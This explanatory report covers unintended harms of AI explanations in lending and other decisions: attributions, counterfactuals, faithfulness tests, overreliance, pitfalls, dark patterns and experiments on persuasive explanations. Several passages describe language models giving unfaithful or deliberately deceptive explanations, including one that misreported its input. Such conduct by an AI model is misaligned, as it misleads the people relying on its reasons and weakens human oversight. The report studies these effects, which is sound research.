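# Unintended Harms of AI Explanations and Why the Evidence Is Scattered

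## What AI explanations are and what they are meant to do

An AI explanation is information that tells a person why or how an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a particular output. People need this because many of the most accurate systems learn their behaviour from data, and the resulting model, such as a network of millions of numbers or hundreds of combined decision trees, does not show the reasons for its outputs in a form people can read. Researchers call such a model a black box, and they call the field that tries to explain its outputs explainable AI, or XAI. Most accounts trace the name to a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, but MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. Explanations are meant to help people understand what a system does, check it and contest it, but they can also cause harm. Martens, Shmueli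 and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn of harms ranging from wrong decisions to leaked private data.

Lending is the field's standard example. Pratama and Tseng (2026) point out in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that in most jurisdictions, a person a lender turns down has a right to know why.

### One loan application

Suppose a woman with an annual income of £30,000 asks a bank for a loan, and a model that has learned from past loans gives her a risk score of 0.58. The bank lends only below 0.5, so it refuses. (The threshold comes from the scenario in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law whose participants answered as a bank's in-house legal adviser.)

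The loan officer who opens her file may see a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP and LIME are the two standard methods. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The software replaces many combinations of features with ordinary values, records how the model's output changes, and scores each feature by its average effect. These scores add up to the difference between the applicant's risk score and the average. If the average is 0.30 and hers is 0.58, the attribution might be +0.15 for low income, +0.10 for a large loan, +0.05 for a short credit history, and −0.02 for a steady job. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Because the copies are all close to the original, the formula holds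 only for applicants much like her.

A list of this kind explains the score but not the refusal. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out that such a list doesn't show whether changing the income or the loan amount alone would have been enough, whether it would have taken both, or whether even both would have failed. For example, a model might refuse anyone whose income is low or whose loan is large. If our applicant has both problems, the Shapley rule assigns half the blame to each, but fixing only one would not reverse the refusal.

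She probably wants a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the input would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses the same case, in which a bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have lent at £45,000. The bank can give this explanation without disclosing the inside of the model. The usual aim is to find the smallest change that flips the result, though Wachter and colleagues concede that the smallest is not always the most helpful, since some facts about a person cannot change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ask for a set of inputs that flips the decision when no smaller part of the set would. In the toy model above, that set is income and loan amount together. One refusal may have several such sets, and somebody has to choose which of them she sees.

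The loan officer, who has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation, may prefer to see similar past cases. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind an IBM toolkit of explanation methods, describes an officer who checks an approval by looking at similar applicants whom the bank also approved. The toolkit's online demonstration, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), lists similar past customers with their repayment outcomes and highlights the values they share with the current applicant. Such comparisons are close to useless to an applicant who has been refused. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of an engineer who might well benefit from learning that an applicant's credit score resembled Person B's, although the applicant can do nothing with that information.

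Language models have added explanations in prose. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave three small open models 21 facts about a loan and asked each for the probability of full repayment and a short explanation in the same reply. That explanation is the model's written reasoning, also called chain of thought when it sets out steps. Pratama and Tseng produced explanations that look much the same to a reader but come from a model that had no part in the decision. They kept a conventional scoring model and had a small language model turn the scoring model's strongest attributions into two or three sentences.

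Documentation of the training data doesn't cover any single decision, so it is more a related transparency practice than an explanation of this refusal. But it bears on whether the model could assess her reliably. Pratama and Tseng, for example, report that their data contain 32,581 applications, of which about 22% ended in default. Nearly a tenth have no interest rate, and the maximum recorded age is 144 and the maximum job tenure 123 years. Arya and colleagues also include methods that summarise a dataset by picking out a few representative records.

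### Explaining afterwards, or reading the model directly

SHAP, LIME and most counterfactual methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has been trained. The alternative is a model simple enough to read. The officer could follow the branches of a small decision tree from income to loan amount to refusal, without a second algorithm to explain it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on models of this kind. Lenders mostly use black boxes instead because they predict better, though Pratama and Tseng, summarising a decade of credit benchmarks, call the margin over a regularised logistic regression material but not overwhelming.

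Simple models can also become hard to read as they grow. Arya and colleagues doubt that a combination of short if-then rules stays readable once there are tens of them. Even when a model is readable, the reason for a decision may lie partly outside it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a bank that may lend to a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. Written reasoning fits neither category well, because the system that gives the answer also writes the explanation, but readers can't work out the computation from the text.

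### Purposes, and whose they are

Martens and colleagues count five purposes for AI explanations, and at a bank these tend to belong to different people. Managers want staff to adopt the system. The bank has to justify refusing a loan to its customer. The loan officer needs to catch a bad recommendation before it becomes a decision, and data scientists look for faults in the model and its training data so that they can improve both. Anyone involved may also hope to learn about borrowers and the model over time. Some of these people care about a single case, while others, such as executives and regulators, care about the model's behaviour as a whole and will get little from even the best explanation of one refusal.

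An explanation can therefore succeed for one person and fail for another. The SHAP list may help a data scientist debug the model, but Martens and colleagues use the same list, given to a lay applicant, as an example of incoherence. The £45,000 counterfactual gives the applicant a target, but it tells an auditor only about one change to one case. It also does not show that the applicant would be a better risk at the higher income. Why the system refused her is a separate question from why she is not creditworthy, since a model can predict well from stand-ins for the real causes.

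The goals of adoption and error detection conflict directly. If officers accept more recommendations once they see explanations, a manager who wanted adoption will count that as a success. But detecting errors requires officers to reject recommendations that are wrong, and a general rise in acceptance may mean that they have stopped doing so. The bank and its customer may also want different things from an explanation. *The explanation dialogues* acknowledges this but sets it aside by assuming that the bank explains voluntarily and truthfully.

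### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. An explanation that cites stable employment is unfaithful if the model never used employment, even if the explanation sounds sensible. A faithful explanation does not guarantee a good decision, because the model's reasons may be bad.

Researchers cannot directly look up what a large model computed, so they test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly. The metric in Arya and colleagues' toolkit tests an attribution by replacing one feature at a time with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scoring feature, and measuring the model's confidence in its original answer. It restores each feature before replacing the next. If the scores are right, replacing the highest-scoring features should reduce confidence the most.

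For written reasoning, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer, and a variant of the question that differs in one or two details. It predicts the answer to the variant, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

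(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% would score 0.3, because it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Written explanations therefore carry information about a model's behaviour. But 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The predictors were language models rather than people such as loan officers, and an explanation might help with prediction without describing the computation behind the behaviour.

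Other tests compare prose with attributions, so any errors in the attributions affect the test. Pratama and Tseng audited one case in which their language model misreported its input, reversing the direction of three of the four factors it had received. Whether the input was faithful is less certain, because in the same system SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features but only loosely on their order.

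### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude that may not match a person's behaviour. For example, an officer may distrust a system that she has to use.

These cases are harder to count than the definitions suggest. If a loan officer would have refused a sound applicant anyway, and the system wrongly recommends refusal, the usual count records over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which dealt with this by asking participants to decide first, showing them the advice, and letting them revise. This design separates influence from agreement, but it matches real lending decisions less closely if officers see the recommendation from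 the start. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices rather than people who make such decisions for a living.

### Three experimental conditions

Researchers can measure how an explanation affects decisions by comparing people who work alone, people who receive AI advice, and people who receive the same advice with an explanation. Many reports of success compare the last group with people working alone, which combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the explanation. If people judge 60% of loans correctly on their own, 70% with advice, and 71% with advice and an explanation, the advice accounts for ten of the eleven percentage points gained.

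The measured benefit of AI explanations depends heavily on the comparison. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. Advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76) compared with no support, but by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of support without an explanation. Even the smaller gain may be overstated, since it was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation (attribution, counterfactual or set of examples) made no significant difference.

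Only a comparison of AI advice with an explanation and AI advice without one isolates the explanation's effect on people's decisions. This comparison matters as much for measuring harm as for measuring benefit, because an adverse outcome is one that is worse for someone than it would have been without the explanation.

Average accuracy can still hide changes in how people rely on AI. Imagine 100 loan decisions on which the AI is right 80 times. Without explanations, officers follow 60 of the 80 good recommendations and 10 of the 20 bad ones, so they make 70 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow 66 of the good recommendations and 16 of the bad ones, and again make 70 correct decisions. Underreliance has fallen a little, but officers now accept 80% of the bad recommendations instead of 50%.

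## What counts as an unintended adverse outcome

An unintended adverse outcome of an AI explanation is a harm that the explanation caused and nobody intended. For example, the imaginary loan officers accept 16 bad recommendations instead of 10 when they see explanations. A bad recommendation means lending to someone who will default or refusing someone who would have repaid, so each extra mistake harms the bank or an applicant. The recommendations are the same with and without explanations, so the explanations caused the six extra mistakes. The harm was unintended if the bank added the explanations to help its staff catch errors.

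An explanation can harm someone who never reads it. A loan applicant may be refused because of a feature attribution that only the loan officer saw. The harm can also be a loss of time or privacy rather than a wrong decision. False beliefs are harder to classify, because a person can misjudge a system for years without acting on the mistake. If every false belief counted as a harm, almost any misreading would qualify. It is more useful to treat a false belief as a risk and look at what people do because of it.

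Six is also a net figure. The explanations may have led officers to reject four bad recommendations and accept ten others. An experiment can show that explanations made a group's decisions worse, but it usually can't identify which applicants would have received a better decision without them.

### Defects, null results and bad advice

An explanation can have a technical defect without harming anyone. Suppose a bank's software reverses the sign on an applicant's job tenure, so that a point in her favour appears to count against her. If nobody opens the file, the bug causes no adverse outcome. A faithfulness test might find the reversed sign, but only evidence about people can show whether it harmed anyone. A correct explanation can also cause harm if people draw the wrong conclusion from it.

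A null result is not evidence of harm, but it doesn't rule harm out either, because a study can miss a small effect and opposite effects can cancel out. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested two kinds of counterfactual explanation. A point counterfactual names one value that would have changed the output, such as an income of £45,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of values. Both increased people's reliance on the AI compared with a control group, but only the increase from interval counterfactuals was statistically significant. Whether that increase was good or bad depends on whether the advice people relied on was right.

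People also follow bad advice that comes with no explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking for health questions, cites earlier findings that people tend to trust algorithmic recommendations without being told how the algorithm works. An officer who accepts a bad recommendation with an explanation may well have accepted it without one, so only the six extra mistakes count against the explanations.

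### Pitfalls and dark patterns

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) defined a pitfall as an unanticipated and unintended negative effect of AI explanations. Such effects can lead users to act against their own interests, align users' decisions with a third party's, or exploit users' mental shortcuts. The paper's examples are misplaced trust, overestimating or underestimating what the AI can do, and relying too heavily on certain forms of explanation.

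In their later journal article, also titled *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) refer to the effects of *adding* explanations, which fits a comparison between advice with an explanation and advice without one. They point out that pitfalls lie in how a particular person interprets a particular explanation, not in the explanation itself, so a designer may not be able to find them by inspecting the explanation alone. They warn that a pitfall may become detectable only after people have used the explanation and behaved in ways its designers didn't expect. They add that a pitfall may exist without causing harm.

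A dark pattern is a design that someone has deliberately made to trick users. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for user interfaces in general, and Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, applied it to explanations. They took five categories from earlier research on interface design and imagined what each would look like:

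| Category | What it means for explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupting a user who wants an explanation | A click on "Why was this recommended to me?" also opens the advertisement |
| Obstruction | Making explanations hard to find or understand | The explanation runs to many pages of technical language |
| Sneaking | Using explanations for a hidden purpose | A map service explains a route by naming shops along it that the user has visited |
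| Interface interference | Steering users towards the provider's preferred settings | A financial adviser program preselects "hide explanations" |
| Forced action | Demanding something before giving the explanation | An online shop gives its reasons only after the customer has placed an order |

Chromik and colleagues proposed these as possibilities and did not observe them in use. They also distinguish dark patterns from anti-patterns, which involve poor design but no deception. In software engineering, an anti-pattern is a commonly used solution that works badly even though a proven alternative exists.

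It is often impossible to tell from the screen alone whether a harm was intended. Chromik and colleagues concede that even an honest designer will struggle to explain a system with hundreds of inputs. An explanation that lists every input will overwhelm users, which resembles obstruction. A short list may distort their picture of the system, and a company could use it to leave out sensitive factors such as family status. In one of their examples, a system assesses a person's creditworthiness and shows the bank employee only reasons that nobody could contest, in order to protect the bank's reputation. A designer who only wanted a readable screen could produce the same list. An experiment can show whether such a list makes decisions worse, but evidence of intention has to come from elsewhere, such as the company's internal documents.

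Ehsan and Riedl also note that someone who discovers a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern by using it deliberately. Deliberately misleading explanations can win people's trust. In a study of more than 200 people, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as correct answers with ordinary ones.

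### The robots and the Q-values

The idea of a pitfall grew out of an experiment that Ehsan and Riedl ran with five colleagues. The study, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), first appeared as a preprint in 2021. Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped inside a protective dome on another planet. Only a robot could fetch their food from a depot beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The participants watched videos of three robots attempting the trip and could not intervene.

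The robots used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards through trial and error. The program keeps a table with a number, the Q-value, for each action in each situation. A Q-value estimates how much reward the program will collect in total if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. During training, the program corrects the number after every step:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

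Here α sets how large the correction is, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After training, the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value. If the Q-values are 2 for moving left, 7 for moving right and 4 for waiting, it moves right.

Q-values are accurate in that the robot chooses its actions by comparing them. But each correction overwrites the previous number, so the table doesn't record whether moving right is worth 7 because a boulder is coming from the left or because the depot is close. As Ehsan and colleagues put it, the numbers show the relative strength of each action but not the reason for it.

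All three robots used the same trained program and took the same steps, differing only in the text or numbers that appeared as they moved. The rationale robot gave reasons in everyday language, generated by a separate text model. The action robot only announced its moves, for example "I will move right." The numbers robot displayed its current Q-values without labels, and the researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to. The researchers included the action robot and the numbers robot as baselines and did not intend either to explain anything.

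One group of participants was 96 undergraduates on an AI course at a large American university, who had already sat exams on reinforcement learning. The other was 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who reported no knowledge of programming or AI and had never taken an AI class. Everyone watched six videos in which the robots sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They then ranked the robots first, second and third, without ties, on five qualities: how understandable the explanations were, how confident they felt in the robot's ability, how intelligent it was, how friendly it was, and how willing they would be to give it a second chance. They had to write a reason for each ranking.

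The rationale robot ranked highest overall. Its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the action robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the numbers robot. But the AI students ranked the numbers robot as more intelligent than the action robot, even though they found it harder to understand. Intelligence was the only quality on which either group ranked the numbers above the action robot's plain announcements. The Mechanical Turk workers preferred the action robot to the numbers robot on everything except intelligence, where they showed no preference among the three.

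The written answers suggest that the two groups valued the numbers for almost opposite reasons. The students took them as a sign that the robot had a method. One felt that the mathematics had "an aura of intelligence", and another was impressed that there were calculations at all, despite not understanding them. Many also expected to use the numbers to debug the robot or predict its behaviour, although they could not have learned from Q-values why it failed. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and a few even guessed that the numbers were related to reward, so not all of this confidence was misplaced.

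Some of the workers without AI training were impressed because they could not follow the numbers. One wrote that they could not understand the robot's output and therefore "deemed it to be intelligent". Others assumed that numbers are more precise than words. Participants in this group also took the action robot's announcements as confirmation that it was working properly, because the announcements matched its movements. The robot's designers had not planned this use.

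### What the rankings can show

Ehsan and colleagues showed the unlabelled numbers in good faith and expected neither group to be impressed by them, so the study is a clear example of an unintended effect. It is much weaker on the other two tests. Participants watched videos and made no decisions that could leave them worse off, and Ehsan and Riedl say that the laboratory setting limited the possible harm. The study shows a mistaken impression that might lead to harm if, say, an operator left a failing robot running because its numbers made it look clever.

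The experiment also compared the three kinds of output without including a silent robot, so it can't show that the numbers raised anyone's opinion of the robot above what it would have been with no output. Rankings give only an order, so a student who placed the numbers robot above the action robot may have thought both were stupid. All three robots ran the same program, so the correct answer on intelligence was a three-way tie, which the form did not allow. Students who saw no difference would presumably have ranked the robots more or less at random. Random rankings largely cancel out, so the students' preference is probably real, though its practical size is hard to judge.

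The AI students also ranked the rationale robot as the most intelligent, which by the same reasoning was just as mistaken. Its text came from a model that writes plausible reasons for an action as if a person had taken it, so the text was less closely connected to the robot's actual computation than the Q-values were. Ehsan and Riedl based their case on the Q-values, but the rationales were more popular and may be the greater risk.

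The researchers could not randomly assign people to have AI training, and students differ from online workers in other ways, so the comparison between the groups also needs some care. In a direct comparison, the students ranked the numbers robot significantly higher than the online workers did on confidence, second chance and understandability, but not on intelligence. The claim that AI training strengthens people's faith in numbers therefore rests more on those three rankings and the written comments than on the striking result about intelligence.

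Many studies of this kind also rely on what people report about a system, which is an unreliable guide to how they use it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, participants who expressed more trust in the AI used its explanations more often in their decisions. But the correlation was only 0.26, so differences in trust accounted for about 7% of the variation in use. Participants who trusted the AI more also used the underlying evidence less, with a correlation of −0.29. Stated trust predicts behaviour, but far too weakly to replace a count of bad decisions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* measured reliance instead for this reason, and lists other criticisms of trust questionnaires, including bias and misunderstood answer scales.

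### An explanation with no content

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information. A bank might tell an applicant that the system refused her loan because its calculation led to a refusal. The word comes from social psychology, where researchers found that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in a program that recommends food. They split 30 people into groups that received a real explanation, a placebic one or none, and found that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. With so few people, similar results are weak evidence that the two kinds have the same effect.

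Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Some received "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect what the model did. Fewer of these people followed the AI's advice than in the group without explanations. Unlike placebic explanations, bogus ones have content, but the result is still evidence against the idea that anything resembling a reason will persuade people.

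When an empty explanation raises trust, its presence alone causes the effect. Whether anyone is worse off depends on the system behind it. People who trust a food recommender a little more may eat better, but only if its recommendations are good. The effect may also be intended or unintended. A developer may ship a template without noticing that it explains nothing, but a bank that writes empty reasons to discourage complaints has built a dark pattern.

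Chromik and colleagues suggest that researchers test new explanations against placebic ones as well as against no explanation. Comparing with no explanation gives the total effect, including any harm, and comparing with a placebic explanation shows how much of that effect depends on the content. If officers accept just as many bad recommendations with a placebic explanation as with a real one, improving the content is unlikely to solve the problem.

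### When trust falls, or the bank loses

A fall in trust may be the right result of an explanation. Suppose an explanation shows an officer that the model scored an applicant highly because of a recorded job tenure of 123 years. She will trust the model less, check the file and perhaps reject the recommendation. A trust questionnaire would record this as a decline, even though it leaves nobody worse off.

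The outcome is different if people lower their trust for a bad reason. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people a system that classified images and explained its answers. When the explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they had seen it at work. If they then rejected correct answers, the explanations would have caused underreliance. So knowing whether trust rose or fell isn't enough to tell whether an explanation did harm.

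An explanation can also help one person and harm another. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn from an explanation that the model counted someone else's debt, contest the decision and get her loan. The bank then has to pay staff to reopen the case, and its reputation may suffer if she tells a newspaper. Chromik and colleagues expect companies to hold back honest explanations for fear of such consequences. If "someone is worse off" includes the bank, this is an adverse outcome, though most people would call it a success. Ehsan and Riedl's 2021 definition covers only what happens to users, so it would exclude this case. But if only the loan officer works with the system, the applicant isn't a user either, so the definition would also leave out some of the people with the most to lose.

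It is better to name who bears each loss than to add gains and losses together. The bank's losses are then adverse for the bank, and the applicant's loan is a benefit to her. Whether the bank deserved protection from those losses is a separate moral question. It may well deserve protection if an explanation helps a competitor copy its model, but hardly if the explanation reveals its own mistake.

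### Harms that designers know about

Suppose a lender's own tests show that officers accept more bad recommendations when they see explanations, and the lender keeps the explanations anyway. Ehsan and Riedl hold that intention can arise from perverse incentives, such as putting growth and adoption ahead of responsible conduct, which would move this lender towards a dark pattern. Chromik and colleagues require purposeful deception, so on their definition the lender's reason matters. If the lender wants officers to have misplaced confidence because that raises the number of loans, the deception is purposeful and the harm is no longer unintended. If the lender keeps the explanations because officers work faster with them, and it would rather avoid the extra mistakes, the harm is still unintended, but the lender has knowingly accepted it and bears more blame than it did before the tests. Ehsan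 and Riedl caution that designers should not treat a lack of intention as an excuse.

This case also shows a problem with the word "unanticipated" in their definition. They appear to mean unanticipated by the designers, since they identify pitfalls by the gap between designers' expectations and users' behaviour. But then the same screen could cause the same mistakes at two banks and count as a pitfall only at the bank whose designers knew less of the research and so didn't expect them. Designers can also expect a general kind of effect but miss a specific one. Ehsan and colleagues cite the research on placebic explanations, so they knew that explanations without content can create trust, but the reaction to the Q-values still surprised them.

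Alternatively, "unanticipated" could mean unknown to the research field. Overreliance would then have stopped counting some time ago. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) treats it as established that explanations in ordinary language supporting an AI's answer cause overreliance, because people believe plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. It proposes showing such explanations only when a user's trust is low, in the hope of reducing underreliance "without an equal increase" in overreliance. The system's designers foresaw that some users might follow more bad advice, but they plainly did not want this to happen. It would be odd to stop counting such harms once researchers had documented them, since people would still follow wrong advice.

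For these reasons, it makes more sense to ask only whether anyone intended the harm, and to treat foresight as a matter of responsibility. Overreliance still qualifies as unintended. A bank that adds written explanations to its loan software in 2026 may not want its officers to accept more bad recommendations, but enough is now known for it to foresee that they might.

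## When explanations lead people to follow wrong advice

People accepted bad recommendations from machines long before anyone added explanations, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Several experiments suggest that explanations can make it worse, although the evidence is less consistent than some summaries imply. Explanations had looked like a remedy because, as Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, earlier work mostly associated automation bias with opaque or highly automated systems. A loan officer who can see why the model favours an applicant, for example, should be able to notice when the reason is bad.

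### How a reason can weaken scrutiny

People may treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Suppose the loan officer sees that the model scored an applicant on income, loan amount and credit history, the same things she would have looked at. She may conclude that the model is good at judging loans. She could be right about the model in general, but she has learned little about whether this applicant's score is right, because the software produces the same kind of list when the score is wrong.

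Written explanations can be an even poorer guide, since a language model can argue fluently for a right or a wrong answer. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones (*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*). The deception was deliberate, but the result shows that a convincing explanation can support a false claim.

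People may also read an explanation instead of checking the advice. The officer would otherwise have to open the file and read the payslips to test a recommendation, but now she can read the explanation instead. This feels like checking, even though the explanation comes from the same system as the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers some direct evidence from eye tracking. When participants saw explanations of the AI's advice, they looked more at the explanation area and less at the shift plan they had to decide on. The researchers concluded that explanations had replaced independent verification. However, participants accepted no more advice than before and were no more confident in their decisions. They may have looked at the plan less because they checked less, or because they found what they needed sooner.

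Finally, people may shift responsibility to the system. An officer who expects to defend a decision has a motive to examine it carefully, and she loses some of that motive if she sees the decision as the system's. Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations encourage this shift because people more readily hold an actor responsible when they can see its reasons. A model that displays reasons looks more like a colleague, and the effect would resemble social loafing, in which people put less effort into shared tasks.

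These routes could all operate at once, but they call for different remedies. If the officer overrates the system's competence, the bank could show her how often it is wrong. If she has stopped opening files, the bank could make her record a judgement before she sees the advice. If she no longer feels responsible, the bank could ask her to justify her decisions. All three routes could make her follow good advice more often, as well as bad advice.

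### What researchers knew by 2021

In the 2021 paper *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to classify reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

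Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues reported a different pattern in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across several experiments with 3,800 participants in total, they showed people identical models for estimating apartment prices but varied whether participants could see the model's inner workings. Those who could see them didn't generally follow the model more closely, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which the researchers tentatively attributed to information overload. People can therefore become worse at catching errors without deferring more overall, which a measure of general reliance wouldn't detect.

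### Opposing effects in a car-pricing experiment

Matschak and colleagues tested the routes through competence and responsibility. They asked 200 people recruited online to decide whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received AI recommendations, and 102 also saw a SHAP explanation with a few features. Participants gave an initial judgement, could then change it, and never learned whether they were right.

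The original model was 98% accurate, which would have left almost no bad advice to study, so the researchers altered some of its input data until half of its recommendations were wrong. They counted harmful switches, where a participant abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation, and helpful switches, where a participant abandoned a wrong judgement for a correct recommendation. On average, people made more harmful switches (about one) than helpful ones (0.6) across the twelve cars, which is unsurprising given that half the advice was wrong.

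After the twelve tasks, participants rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that splits the link between perceived transparency and harmful switches into a direct part and two indirect parts. Each indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along its path.

| Link from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Calculation | Effect |
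|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches. These indirect effects through trust and responsibility add up to 0.428 and outweigh the direct effect.

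The experiment provides much weaker evidence about explanations themselves, because these figures concern *perceived* transparency. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they could not assign how transparent each participant found the AI. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, with a correlation of 0.230. Their correlation with harmful switches was only 0.105, or roughly 0.3 extra harmful switches per person across twelve cars. With 200 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this one isn't significant, and neither are the correlations with trust (0.097) and responsibility (0.100). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that explanations increased trust, shifted responsibility or caused more mistakes, though all of the differences are in that direction.

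The same problem affects the proposed mechanism. More deferential people might find the AI clear, think it competent, hold it responsible and follow it more often without any one of these causing another. Participants also rated the AI after making their decisions, so someone who had switched to its answers several times may have rated it highly to justify switching. Perceived transparency and trust were highly correlated (0.774), so few participants were high on one and low on the other. The negative direct effect depends on comparisons among such people, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

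Measured attitudes can be consistent with a mechanism without showing that changing the attitude would change behaviour. To show that responsibility matters, researchers would have to manipulate it. They could tell half the participants that they must defend each decision to an expert afterwards, and give explanations to half of each group. If explanations increased harmful switches only among people who didn't expect to defend their decisions, that would be good evidence that explanations have this effect through responsibility.

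Matschak and colleagues also emphasise that they found no comparable mechanism for correct advice. None of the separate links to helpful switches was statistically significant. But the total effect of perceived transparency on helpful switches was 0.174, nearly identical to its total effect on harmful ones. The simplest reading is that people who found the AI transparent deferred to it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

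### Persuasive explanations from a language model

A larger experiment tested whether more persuasive explanations lead to more mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each. Half judged whether a student would pass a class, and half judged whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, partly to encourage people to read it.

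Before collecting data, the researchers hypothesized that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and lower accuracy. Neither hypothesis was well supported. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). Reliance differed, but only neutral explanations clearly increased it compared with showing the prediction alone. Somewhat persuasive explanations produced a similar but less certain increase, and reliance was lower again with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language off-putting. Efforts to detect overreliance should therefore examine neutral explanations as well as persuasive ones.

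Greater reliance did not make people more accurate, even though GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. To see why, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at correct and incorrect predictions. When participants saw only the prediction, they followed correct ones noticeably more often than incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell the difference. With explanations, they followed incorrect predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct ones. We would expect this pattern if explanations cause overreliance. However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

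People who saw the extremely persuasive text also took much longer to decide, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. They may have been rereading it or arguing with it, but the extra time did not make their decisions more accurate.

*Evaluating the False Trust* (Biswas et al., 2026) found a similar effect with a language model's written reasoning and with post hoc explanations. Both made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on one model or one way of writing explanations.

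### Explanations and rejected ideas

Most of these experiments used online participants with no special knowledge of the task. A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs challenges for projects with a social purpose, is closer to real work. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage proposals. Some evaluators worked alone, some received an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some received the recommendation with a written rationale.

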